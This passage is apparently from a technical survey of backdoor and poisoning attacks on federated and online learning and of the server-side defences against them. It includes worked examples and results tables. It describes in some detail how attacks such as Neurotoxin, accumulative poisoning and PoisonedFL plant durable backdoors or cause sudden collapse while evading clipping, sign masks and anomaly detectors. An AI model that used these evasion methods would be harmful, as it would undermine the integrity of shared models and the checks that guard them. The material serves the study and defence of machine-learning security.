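Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, explain that an attacker can most easily outweigh honest clients where the honest gradients are small. Large neural networks have many directions in which their parameters can move with little effect on ordinary accuracy, and in such a direction a modest value is enough. If nine equally weighted honest clients each send at most 0.01, a tenth client can outweigh them by sending a little over 0.09 with the opposite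 sign. It can copy the honest clients in every other direction, so its update as a whole looks ordinary.

Three masks use this idea or a related one:

- A sign-agreement mask adds up the signs in each coordinate, counting +1 or −1 per client. If the total is too close to zero, the server sets that coordinate to zero. Wang and colleagues then apply a trimmed mean to the coordinates that remain.
- The robust learning rate of Ozdayi and colleagues uses the same count, but the server reverses the step in coordinates where clients disagree. The aim is to move the model away from the backdoor.
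- SparseFed clips each client's update, averages the updates and applies only the k largest coordinates of the result. The server stores the rest and adds them to the next round's average.

Suppose four honest clients, A to D, and one attacker, E, send these gradients:

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
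| D | 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| E | 3 | −3 | −2 | −0.1 |

E's backdoor needs negative values in coordinates 2 and 3. E's update has length 4.7, shorter than A's or B's, so clipping at 5.1 does not change it. A holds rare data that produce a large value in coordinate 4. Across the updates, the signs in the four coordinates add up to 5, −1, 3 and −1. If the server requires a total of at least 3, positive or negative, it accepts only coordinates 1 and 3.

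| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest clients | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Mean of all five | 3.8 | −0.6 | −0.16 | 0.56 |
| Sign mask, then mean | 3.8 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Sign mask, then trimmed mean | 3.67 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Robust learning rate | 3.8 | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.56 |
| Largest coordinate only | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two largest coordinates | 3.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The sign mask stops E in coordinate 2. In coordinate 3, E loses the vote four to one, but its value is large enough to turn the mean negative, which is why Wang and colleagues add the trimmed mean. The robust learning rate reverses E's push in coordinate 2, but it also reverses A's honest contribution in coordinate 4.

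The server blocks E completely in this round if it keeps only the largest coordinate, but lets the backdoor through if it keeps two. It also stores the remainder, so if every client sent the same gradients each round, coordinate 2 would build up by −0.6 a round and reach −4.2 in the seventh. This would exceed the 3.8 in coordinate 1 in magnitude, and the server would apply all of it at once. SparseFed can therefore delay a steady push without removing it, although in practice honest updates change from round to round and an attacker may not take part often enough to keep pushing.

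### How well the masks worked

Wang and colleagues tested the sign mask with a trimmed mean on phishing emails, CIFAR-10 and Twitter posts. They report that it reduced the success of backdoors by 61.6% on average compared with plain averaging, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.2%. The average covers several types of attack, so some backdoors probably kept much more of their effect than others.

The robust learning rate gave clearer results on simple backdoors. In the Fashion-MNIST test where clipping and noise had failed, it cut the backdoor's success from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy only from 93.4% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, with 4 malicious clients out of 40, success fell from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% of marked images that a clean model got wrong. Both tests used IID data, which suit a rule that relies on honest clients agreeing. The server also has to set the threshold above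 the number of malicious clients in a round, and it can only guess that number.

Panda and colleagues tested SparseFed on more uneven data, with each simulated CIFAR-10 device holding five images from a single class. The coordinated attack that had succeeded completely under clipping had a 4.6% success rate against SparseFed. The rate was 23% on CIFAR-100 and about 2% on Fashion-MNIST. In another test in the same paper, also on CIFAR-10 with 2% of devices malicious, the rate was 25.6%, so the protection appears to vary considerably with the training set-up.

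SparseFed needs its clipping step. Without it, attackers could enlarge their updates until their own coordinates were the largest, and they made the model give all the chosen images the false label. Even attackers who knew in advance which coordinates the server would apply gained little when updates were clipped.

SparseFed picks coordinates from the combined update, so it could work with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, if clients could prove that they had clipped theirs. A sign mask would require further cryptography because it has to count each client's signs. Panda and colleagues sketch a proof of an update's length that they think a phone could produce in under 30 seconds, but they did not build it.

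### Neurotoxin

An attacker can also use a mask. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) confines a backdoor to coordinates that honest clients rarely change, with the aim of making it survive after the malicious clients stop taking part. Honest training usually erases a backdoor within a few dozen rounds, because honest clients keep changing the parameters it depends on.

Most of an honest update's length comes from a small share of its coordinates. The attacker takes the previous round's combined update, finds the largest coordinates (the top 1%, for example) and trains the backdoor with those coordinates of the gradient set to zero. In the example above, E would send zero in coordinate 1 and keep its values in the others.

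The main tests used a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments. The backdoor made the model complete a common phrase about a group of people with an insult. The table shows how many rounds the backdoor kept working more than half the time after the attacker left. The server clipped every update as tightly as it could without harming training.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
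|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |
| Shorter attack, no noise | 17 | 70 |
| Shorter attack, weak noise | 13 | 41 |

A durable backdoor helps an attacker avoid detection because it needs fewer malicious updates. In the shorter attack, one malicious device took part in 40 rounds and supplied roughly 0.2% of all updates. Zhang and colleagues also tested one detector, which flags updates that a neural network can't reconstruct well, but it failed to keep the backdoor out of a model for handwritten digits. This result is weak evidence of stealth because they didn't test the distance, sign or history checks that a server might use.

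Adding noise shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor by about 41% and that of the ordinary backdoor by about 24%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that benign updates already disturb the parameters an ordinary backdoor uses, so a little extra noise affects it less.

In the test, SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin's backdoor but did not remove it, and the backdoor still outlasted the ordinary attack's. SparseFed should have worked well against Neurotoxin, because it applies only the largest coordinates of the update and Neurotoxin avoids those. Part of the reason it did not may be that the server stores the changes it leaves out, so small changes that always point the same way can build up until the server applies them.

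A sign mask might do better, because honest values in neglected coordinates are often mostly noise and their signs disagree, though some would agree by chance. If one attacker joined nine honest clients whose signs were random, and the mask required at least eight of the ten signs to match, about 9% of the attacker's coordinates would pass in each round. A model with millions of parameters would still receive many small changes towards the backdoor.

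### Hidden gradients

Some defences against adversarial examples hide the gradients an attacker would use to alter an input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. They overcame six of the seven completely and one partly. For example, when a defence included a step with no useful gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate how to change the input.

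Hiding the gradient with respect to the input doesn't hide the gradient with respect to the parameters, which training requires. Suppose the one-parameter model rounds x to the nearest whole number before multiplying it by θ. Changing x from 1.2 to 1.3 doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient with respect to x is zero. But if the attacker gives x = 1.2 the false answer 0 when θ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is +1, and a step with β = 0.1 moves θ to 0.9.

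Label flipping requires no gradients, but gradient matching requires the attacker to calculate how changing each pixel would change the parameter gradient. If the victim's model prevents this calculation, the attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, make the poison with that model and use it against the victim's model. Hong and colleagues cite several attacks that use substitute models. The poison may be less effective against the victim's model, as gradient matching was against a network of a different design.

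None of these studies tested whether models with hidden gradients are harder to poison. A direct test would compare poison made on a substitute model with poison made on the protected model. It would also have to separate two effects of a step such as rounding, which could both hide the gradient and erase small pixel changes from the poison.

### What the defences cost

Panda and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with no attackers present. The model had about 6.6 million parameters, so even 50,000 coordinates are less than 1% of the total.

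| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% |
| Clipping | 88.0% |
| Clipping and noise | 70.5% |
| SparseFed, 50,000 coordinates | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, 5,000 coordinates | 83.2% |
| SparseFed, 1,000 coordinates | 79.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8% |
| Median or Krum | 10.0% |

The paper's introduction gives SparseFed's accuracy loss as at most 1%, which doesn't match these figures. The paper gives both 1,000 and 5,000 coordinates as the usual setting for its CIFAR-10 experiments, so the protection described above probably reduced accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points.

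These defences can also slow training. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedGrad* that clipping does so by shortening honest updates along with malicious ones. Ozdayi and colleagues found that the robust learning rate also slowed training, and suggest turning it on only when the model has nearly converged. In their tests this removed backdoors that were already in the model, but the model remains exposed until the defence is turned on. SparseFed needs each client's full update, so its basic form saves no bandwidth, although Panda and colleagues also tested a compressed version.

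These defences may reduce accuracy more for rare groups of data than on average. Suppose a batch has 95 common examples, each with a gradient of +0.1 in some coordinate, and 5 rare ones that the model handles badly, each with a gradient of −4. Their mean is about −0.11, so the step helps the rare examples. After clipping at 1, the mean is about +0.05, and the step makes the model's errors on the rare examples worse. A sign mask can do similar harm, as it did to client A in the example. These studies report accuracy over whole test sets or for the class under attack, but not for rare groups.

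## Experiments on attacks that act late or build up over time

An attacker can choose when to act as well as what to send. Some attackers behave honestly for most of training and only attack late. Others make small changes over many steps that barely affect accuracy but leave the model so fragile that one later batch of data breaks it. A backdoor can also stay inactive after deployment until its trigger appears, but training is over by then, so the defender has no gradients or updates left to inspect.

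### Starting late

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that a backdoor lasted longer if the attacker inserted it when the model had nearly converged. By then honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so they do less to erase the backdoor.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern for label flipping in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, the model made more mistakes on the attacked class during those rounds but recovered soon after they left. When they took part only after round 75, the damage could persist in the final model, especially if the server picked malicious clients in the last rounds.

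The one-parameter model from the first section shows why. With a step size of 0.1, each honest step removes 10% of the remaining distance between θ and its ideal value. If an attack pushes θ away and then stops, about 0.5% of the damage remains after 50 honest steps, compared with 59% after 5.

But an attacker can also start too late. Suppose a steady malicious push would eventually hold θ at some distance from its ideal value. The push covers 88% of that distance in 20 rounds but only 19% in 2. Operators also tend to lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and at a step size of 0.01, 20 rounds cover only 18% of the distance. The lower rate also slows recovery, so 5 honest steps undo about 5% of the damage instead of 41%.

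Damage done late in training lasts longer but takes more rounds to cause. The best time to start depends on how many rounds the attacker needs and how many honest rounds will follow. The slowdown affects data poisoning most, because the learning rate scales the attacker's influence along with everyone else's. An attacker who controls a client's update can compensate by sending a larger one, as in model replacement, unless the server clips it.

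The attacker also has to know when training will end. In online learning it may never end, so a "late" attack means one made shortly before people rely on the model.

### Preparing the model for a collapse

An ordinary poisoning attack on a model that learns from live data lowers accuracy a little at each step, so an operator who watches accuracy can stop training in time. The accumulative poisoning attack of Pang and colleagues is designed to leave no time to react. During an accumulative phase, the attacker poisons a series of training steps with little effect on accuracy. A single later "trigger batch" then makes accuracy collapse. This batch can consist entirely of clean data.

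As the first section showed, a training step raises the held-out loss when the dot product of the held-out gradient and the gradient used in the step is negative. The attacker looks for parameters θ′ at which the trigger batch would do as much harm as possible:

minimise ∇L(V; θ′) · ∇L(S(T); θ′)

subject to L(V; θ′) ≤ L(V; θ) + γ

V is the held-out set, S(T) is the trigger batch, and θ is the model that would have resulted without the preparation. The constant γ limits how much the held-out loss can rise before the trigger batch arrives.

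A model can have a low loss and still collapse after one more training step. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts y as abx. For x = 1, the held-out answer is 2 and the trigger batch gives 2.2, a small difference that sometimes occurs in honest data too. The table compares two versions of the model that make the same prediction, with a step size of 0.1.

| | a = 2.1, b = 1 | a = 21, b = 0.1 |
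|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the trigger batch | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Dot product of the two gradients | −0.05 | −4.41 |
| Prediction after one step | 2.15 | 6.51 |
| The same, with the gradient clipped at 1 | 2.15 | 4.20 |
| The same, with the gradient clipped at 0.1 | 2.12 | 2.31 |

The gradient for b is the error multiplied by a, so b changes sharply when a is large. An attacker who slowly raised a and lowered b, keeping their product constant, would change no predictions until the trigger batch arrived, so an accuracy test before then couldn't distinguish the altered model from the original.

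In a neural network, the attacker can't find such a change by inspection. At each step of the accumulative phase, the attack instead produces a gradient that points as nearly as possible along

∇L(S(t); θ(t)) + λ ∇[∇L(V; θ(t)) · ∇L(S(T); θ(t))]

The first term is the honest gradient for the current batch, which keeps the model accurate. Following the second term lowers the dot product and so makes the trigger batch more harmful. The weight λ balances the two terms. The attack calculates the second term at the model's current parameters. Ideally it would use the parameters the model will have when the trigger batch arrives, but nobody knows these in advance.

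The attacker also has to know in advance what the trigger batch will contain. This is easy for an attacker who supplies that batch, but hard for one who relies on other people's data.

### One step from 82% to 28%

Pang and colleagues simulated federated learning on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 network on clean data for 40 epochs (passes through the data), then ran the accumulative phase for 1,000 steps (two more epochs). Accuracy was 82.09% after this phase. One step on a clean trigger batch reduced it to 27.66%, even though the server clipped gradients at a length of 10.

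The table compares this attack with a single poisoned batch that had no preparation and whose loss was multiplied by 20 to enlarge its gradient. The figures are accuracy in per cent after the harmful step.

| Attack | No clipping | Clipped at 10 | Clipped at 1 | Clipped at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch | 41.12 | 72.07 | 83.39 | 83.68 |
| Accumulative phase, λ = 0.02, then a clean batch | 21.73 | 27.66 | 69.54 | 80.98 |
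| Accumulative phase, λ = 0.08, then a clean batch | 11.17 | 21.17 | 61.87 | 76.55 |

Clipping at 1 stopped the unprepared attack completely, but the prepared model still lost much of its accuracy. Clipping at 0.1 prevented most of the damage at λ = 0.02, but such a tight bound slows honest training.

A tight bound was less effective on handwritten digits, where the server clipped each entry of the gradient separately instead of its overall length. With a bound of 0.1 per entry, accuracy fell from about 98% before the attack to 51.28% after only 200 accumulative steps at λ = 0.08. A single poisoned batch did no noticeable harm under the same bound.

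The preparation takes time to have an effect. In another CIFAR-10 test, accuracy was 84.12% when a clean trigger batch followed 50 accumulative steps, no worse than with ordinary training. It was 63.02% when the batch followed 200 steps and 41.71% when it followed 500. Poisoning the trigger batch as well made the attack faster, reducing accuracy to 34.36% after 200 steps.

Training on clean data for longer before the attack did not consistently protect the model. With each entry clipped at 1, extending clean training from 40 to 100 epochs raised the final accuracy from 43.62% to 80.35% at λ = 0.01, but lowered it from 38.37% to 25.45% at λ = 0.02.

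These results depend on the simulated server adding up the clients' gradients first and clipping only the total. One client can then make the total equal any vector by subtracting what the others send, as in the attack on the plain mean described by Blanchard and colleagues. The simulation treated each of the 100 examples in a batch as a client, so one malicious client had as much control over a step as if it had poisoned the whole batch.

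A server that clips each client's gradient before summing the gradients is much harder for attackers to control. If the server limits each gradient to length η, M malicious clients can together contribute a vector of length at most Mη. Pang and colleagues derive this limit but give no accuracy figures for this kind of clipping. The collapse to 27.66% is therefore poor evidence about servers that clip each update separately, as the federated defences in the previous section do.

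The attacker also had white-box access, meaning it knew the model's full state, which here included the random seeds used in training. The subtraction requires the other clients' updates, which a real client would not normally see.

### Smaller drops from altered images

Pang and colleagues also tested online learning, where the attacker can only alter training images, and can change each pixel only by a limited amount. Accuracy was 83.38% before the attack. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell because of the trigger batch alone, measured from just before that batch.

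| Largest change to a pixel | Poisoned batch without preparation | With an accumulative phase | The same, refining the trigger batch throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 255 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 16 out of 255 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| About 25 out of 255 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |

The preparation helped at every limit, but the largest of these falls was only about a fifth of the fall in the federated simulation. Altered images can only approximate the gradient the attack requires.

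By default, the attacker also poisoned every image in each batch. With 10% of each batch poisoned, a fixed trigger batch lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and one the attacker refined during the accumulative phase lowered it by 6.2 points. An attacker who supplies a small share of a service's data would get results closer to these.

The biggest fall in the main online tests, 12.0 points, also required setting the optimiser's momentum to 1.1 instead of the usual 0.9 during the accumulative phase. Momentum controls how far earlier steps carry over into later ones. The operator chooses it, so an attacker who controls only the data couldn't have changed it.

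### How stealthy the preparation was

The limit on lost accuracy makes the accumulative phase inconspicuous, but accuracy still falls slightly. In the online tests, Pang and colleagues stopped the phase early if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had usually dropped by two or three points in these tests when the trigger batch arrived, and by about 1.3 points in the federated simulation.

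CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the sampling error in measured accuracy is only about 0.4 percentage points. An operator who averaged accuracy over many steps might notice the decline. But accuracy also varies from step to step while a model is still learning, and many operators would not stop a live service over a drop of one or two points.

After the model collapses, the operator can restore a saved copy. But a copy saved late in the accumulative phase may already be fragile and could collapse again on a similar batch. The operator needs a copy from before that phase began, but its start is hard to identify from the accuracy record.

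Pang and colleagues tested the poisoned images from the online attack with four anomaly detectors that use the network's internal features. One measures how densely clean examples surround an image, another estimates how many dimensions the data around it occupy, and the other two fit normal distributions to the clean features. Images from the accumulative phase had less unusual scores than images from an ordinary poisoning attack with pixel changes of the same size.

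The main text plots these scores without choosing a threshold, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The plots support the claim that the new attack is harder to detect than the old one, but they don't show that either would escape a working filter, since a detector could give accumulative images less unusual scores and still flag nearly all of them. There was no comparable test of whether the malicious client's update stood out from the others in the federated attack, which caused the greatest collapse.

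### Comparing the model with an older copy

An attacker who tailors each image to the current model may neglect how older versions of the model would react to it. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, base a defence on this. They run each new example through the current model and a saved copy from some epochs earlier, and measure how far the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. They call the result Memorization Discrepancy:

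D(f(x; θ(t − k)), f(x; θ(t)))

Here f(x; θ) is the model's list of class probabilities, and k is the age of the older copy. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the old model gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the current one gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.15. If the current model gives 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the divergence is 0.58.

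Clean images also have some discrepancy because the model keeps learning, but poisoned ones should have more because the attacker chose their pixels to affect the current model. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the average discrepancy was 0.43 for clean images and 0.73 for poisoned ones when the older copy was 4 epochs old. At 28 epochs, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02.

The separation between poisoned and clean images depended on the network. With VGG-11, poisoned images had a lower average than clean ones at most intervals up to 24 epochs, and a clearly higher average only from 28 epochs. A defender would have to find a suitable interval for each model. Averages also don't show how much the two groups overlap.

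Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction (DSC) is a defence that uses this measure and corrects images instead of discarding them. If an image's discrepancy exceeds a threshold, DSC changes the pixels slightly to lower the model's loss on the image, and repeats this until the discrepancy falls below the threshold or a set number of steps has passed. The threshold is based on clean data seen before the attack and rises with each batch.

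The table compares DSC with ordinary training, gradient clipping and a version of adversarial training that corrects every image regardless of its discrepancy. The figures are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a starting accuracy of 86.3%.

| Defence | Clean data only | After the poisoned batches | After the trigger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 75.7 | 50.4 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2 | 79.7 | 75.1 |
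| Correcting every image | 77.2 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
| DSC | 84.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |

DSC did best under attack, beating clipping by 2.2 points, but clipping was 1.5 points better on clean data. Based on final accuracy alone, an operator should prefer DSC only if they expect attacks on more than about 40% of training runs. DSC also took about 13 times as long per batch as clipping. After the trigger batch, DSC beat clipping by half a point on street-view house numbers (SVHN) and by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100.

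The attack in these tests was not very stealthy. Zhu and colleagues released the trigger batch once the training loss passed a set level, which took one poisoned batch with no defence and three with any of the defences. By then, accuracy in the undefended model had fallen from 86.3% to 75.7%, which an operator monitoring accuracy would have noticed before the trigger batch arrived. The experiment therefore tests how well DSC limits the damage from tailored images more than whether it detects slow, careful preparation.

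On clean CIFAR-10 data, the condition for correcting an image held 28% of the time. That is a high false-alarm rate for a detector, although a false alarm here changes an image only slightly. In a separate test of three thresholds, the strictest let through 12.5% of the poison, the middle one 37.5% and the loosest 87.5%, with accuracies of 80.8%, 83.7% and 87.1% respectively. All three shares of poison are exact multiples of one eighth, which suggests they may be based on very few cases.

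Zhu and colleagues also adapted the idea to federated learning. The server can't correct images there, so they used the discrepancy to decide how to clip gradients. After 500 accumulative steps, accuracy was 79.84%, against 78.95% with ordinary clipping and 69.23% with no defence. The gain over ordinary clipping is less than one point, and they give no range across repeated runs. Accuracy was also measured during the accumulative phase, not after a trigger batch, so the results don't show whether the method would have prevented a collapse.

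### An attacker who knows about the older copy

Zhu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about Memorization Discrepancy and has the same older copy of the model. This attacker adds a third term to the accumulative objective, with a weight that controls how strongly the attack tries to keep the discrepancy low. The more weight it had, the less damage the attack did:

| Weight on low discrepancy | Accuracy before the trigger batch | Accuracy after it |
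|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 80.9% | 69.8% |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 74.9% |

They conclude that evading the measure weakens the attack, which fits the trade-off between damage and detectability in other poisoning attacks. They ran this test on a model with ordinary training rather than one protected by DSC, so it measures how much concealment weakens the attack but not whether the concealment works.

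The most cautious version of the attack left an undefended model at 74.9%, while the original attack left a model protected by DSC at 77.3%. If the cautious poison passed the threshold without correction, it could therefore do more damage to a protected model than the original attack did. Only running the adapted attack against DSC could settle this.

Zhu and colleagues tested DSC against an attacker with less access, who designs the poison on an out-of-date copy of the model. Accuracy after the trigger batch was between 78.2% and 79.7%, up to 2.4 points higher than when the attacker had full access. The attack kept much of its effect, at least over the few batches it lasted here, so the attacker may not need perfect knowledge of the current model.

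### Checking each client against its own past

In federated learning, the server can also compare a client's new update with what that client sent before. *FLDetector* (2022) describes a defence of this kind. An honest client keeps computing gradients from the same data, so its gradient should change from round to round mainly because the model has changed. The server can therefore predict the next one:

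predicted g(k, t) = g(k, t − 1) + H (θ(t) − θ(t − 1))

H describes how gradients change with the parameters, and the server estimates it from earlier rounds. A client gets a high anomaly score if its updates differ from the prediction for several rounds.

The one-parameter model shows which attacks this catches. An honest client with x = 1 and the answer 2 has the gradient θ − 2, so H is 1. Suppose the other clients keep the model on its normal path and θ moves from 1.1 to 1.19.

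| Client | Sent at θ = 1.1 | Predicted at θ = 1.19 | Sent at θ = 1.19 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.9 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Honest until now, then uses the false answer 0 | −0.9 | −0.81 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Uses the false answer 0 in every round | 1.1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Sends +0.5 in every round | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

A late start is risky against this defence because the change stands out against the client's own honest past. However, if the client keeps using the false answer afterwards, the gap lasts only one round, so a score averaged over many rounds may dilute it. In this simple case, a client that flips labels from the beginning leaves no gap. A client that always sends the same vector leaves a small gap, which shrinks as the model settles and θ changes less.

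In practice, honest clients don't exactly match the predictions made for them, because they usually train on random samples of their data and the server only estimates H. An attacker therefore only needs to be about as consistent as a typical honest client. Like other checks on a client's history, the defence suits only deployments where clients return often.

### Pushing in one direction throughout training

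Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that earlier attacks failed against robust rules partly because their malicious updates cancelled each other out across rounds. They measured how often the entries of a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. A sign change means the attacker pushes a parameter in one direction and then in the opposite direction in the next round.

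They tested two existing attacks on handwritten digits, with a server that used the trimmed mean. The first, by Fang and colleagues, adapts its step to the server's rule. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs in its updates changed each round, and the model's error was high. In the last 1,500 or so, more than 40% changed each round and the model recovered, although the attack continued. In the second attack, MPAF, fake clients pull the model towards a random one, and more than 35% of the signs changed in every round.

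An attack builds up much more when it keeps pushing in the same direction. Suppose an attacker pushes a parameter by one unit per round, and the direction reverses at random in 40% of rounds. After 1,500 rounds, the parameter would typically have moved about 47 units, compared with 1,500 if the direction never changed. Honest training would work against both attacks, but it would have far more to undo in the second case.

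PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues propose, fixes the signs at the start. The attacker picks +1 or −1 at random for each parameter and keeps this list, s, for the whole of training. Every fake client sends

g(t) = λ(t) v(t) ⊙ s

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The vector v(t) has length 1 and sets the relative sizes of the entries, and λ(t) sets the overall length. (This λ is unrelated to the weight in accumulative poisoning.)

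The direction is random, so the attacker doesn't need to know which way would raise the loss. A short step in a random direction does little to a large network, but a long enough movement in almost any direction ruins it. Because the attack depends on the total distance covered, the attacker coordinates the pushes from round to round so that they add up, which makes the attack time-coupled.

Each fake client sees only the shared model, which the attacker uses to imitate honest updates. The change in the model since the previous round reveals the combined update. The attacker scales its own last update to the length of the combined update, subtracts it from the combined update, and takes the relative sizes of the entries in the result as v(t). Entries that honest clients change a lot therefore get large malicious values too.

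The attacker sets the length λ(t) to a multiple of the last combined update's length, starting at 8. An update that long might not stand out, because if 120 honest updates were almost entirely independent noise, each would be about 11 times as long as their average.

The attacker then checks whether the defence is blocking the attack by comparing the signs of the model's movement over the past 50 rounds with s. If the server has filtered out the malicious updates, about half of the signs should match by chance. For a model with a million independent parameters, a match of 50.12% is enough to reject chance at the 1% level used in the experiments. If the match is no better than chance, the attacker multiplies the length factor by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5. The attacker can therefore adjust to a defence without knowing which one the server uses.

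### What PoisonedFL achieved

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a random 10% of clients taking part in each round. Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets, combining client updates by plain averaging or with one of eight defences, including the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, clipping and the consistency check of *FLDetector*. The attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and method, the final model did about as well as random guessing, or worse.

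PoisonedFL required less knowledge than the attacks in most earlier experiments. Five of the seven attacks used for comparison had access to the updates of all genuine clients, and two of those five also had access to the server's rule. PoisonedFL had access to neither, yet in most cases it did more damage under the defences. In the remaining cases, it and some of the other attacks reduced the model to random guessing.

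The assumption about fake clients is more demanding, because 240 of the 1,440 clients are fake, or one in six. To reach the same share in a service with 10 million real phones, an attacker would need 2 million fake ones. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop, which is easier than taking over real ones, but an operator who verified devices or accounts might notice the fakes without looking at any gradients.

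The results also measure damage rather than stealth. Xie and colleagues judge the attack by the model's error rate, which an operator with test data can see. They expect the operator to abandon the ruined model, so the attack amounts to a denial of service. PoisonedFL evades the server's rules for combining updates, but unlike accumulative poisoning, it has no accuracy limit.

The fixed direction also gives defenders a pattern to look for. In the basic attack, every fake client in a round sends the same vector. Even if the attacker varied the copies slightly, the signs of a fake client's vector would still match those it sent in earlier rounds.

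Xie and colleagues tried a defence based on this and found that the attacker could defeat it by flipping a small, random share of the signs in each round, while still doing almost as much damage. But this doesn't remove the pattern. If each fake client flipped a random 10% of the signs, any two of its updates would still agree in about 82% of their signs, compared with 50% for unrelated vectors. A server could use this to detect fake clients only if honest clients' signs agreed much less often from one round to the next.

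## What has been proved about detection

A server can look for PoisonedFL's fixed signs only if it remembers which client sent which update. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a server without that memory can't fully counter some attacks. Other proofs concern attackers who move between clients, models with many parameters, backdoors in finished models, and the difference between poisoned data and poisoned updates. Most of these proofs bound the damage an attacker can do, and few give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

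### Servers that ignore who sent what

The theorem covers any training method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names separately in every round. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all fit this description. So does a server that stores every past gradient but not its sender. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

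δσ²/μ

Here δ is the share of malicious clients, and σ² is the variance of honest gradients around the true one. In this section, μ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises near its minimum. The formula doesn't include the number of rounds, so longer training doesn't remove the error. But the theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) malicious clients for a run of t rounds.

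The proof describes two cases that look the same to the server. Suppose there are 1,000 clients, the model has one parameter θ, and σ and μ are both 1.

- **No attackers.** An honest client's gradient is usually θ, but in each round it has a 1% chance of drawing a rare example with the gradient θ − 10. The average gradient is θ − 0.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.1.
- **Sixty attackers.** Every honest gradient is θ, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. In each round about ten of the attackers send θ − 10 and the rest send θ. They choose the number at random, so that it varies just as the number of rare examples would.

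Whether or not there are attackers, the server receives about 990 copies of θ and ten of θ − 10. The median is θ, which is right if the ten unusual values come from attackers and wrong if they are honest. The mean takes the ten values into account, so it is right only if they are honest. The attackers need to know only the current model and how honest gradients vary.

These attackers send conspicuous gradients, but they escape detection because honest clients sometimes send the same ones. A rule that flagged the attackers would flag just as many honest clients when there are no attackers. Tracking which client sent each gradient would distinguish the two cases. Over 100 rounds without attackers, each client sends about one rare gradient. With attackers, each of the 60 attackers sends about 17, and no other client sends any.

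The unavoidable error can be small. A server that chose the midpoint, θ = 0.05, would exceed the lowest loss by only 0.00125 in either case. If the loss were much flatter, with μ = 0.01, the two lowest points would be 10 apart instead of 0.1, and the midpoint would exceed the lowest loss by 0.125. The theorem also proves only that some problems are difficult. But when Karimireddy and colleagues ran the *A Little Is Enough* attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped significantly under every memoryless robust rule they tested.

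### Worker momentum

Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

v(t) = c v(t − 1) + (1 − c) g(t)

The momentum c sets how slowly old gradients fade. The table shows how much honest noise remains and how far a constant malicious shift of half a standard deviation stands out from it. These values hold if honest noise is independent from round to round and the model changes little.

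| Momentum c | Honest noise that remains | Shift, in standard deviations of that noise | Rounds until an old gradient loses 90% of its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 7.1 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 22.4 | 2,302 |

Momentum reduces how far an attacker can shift its vector and stay hidden. At c = 0.99, a client that wants to stay within half a standard deviation of the honest vectors has to cut its shift to about a fourteenth of its size without momentum. Momentum won't expose an attacker who adapts to it, because a malicious client can ignore the formula.

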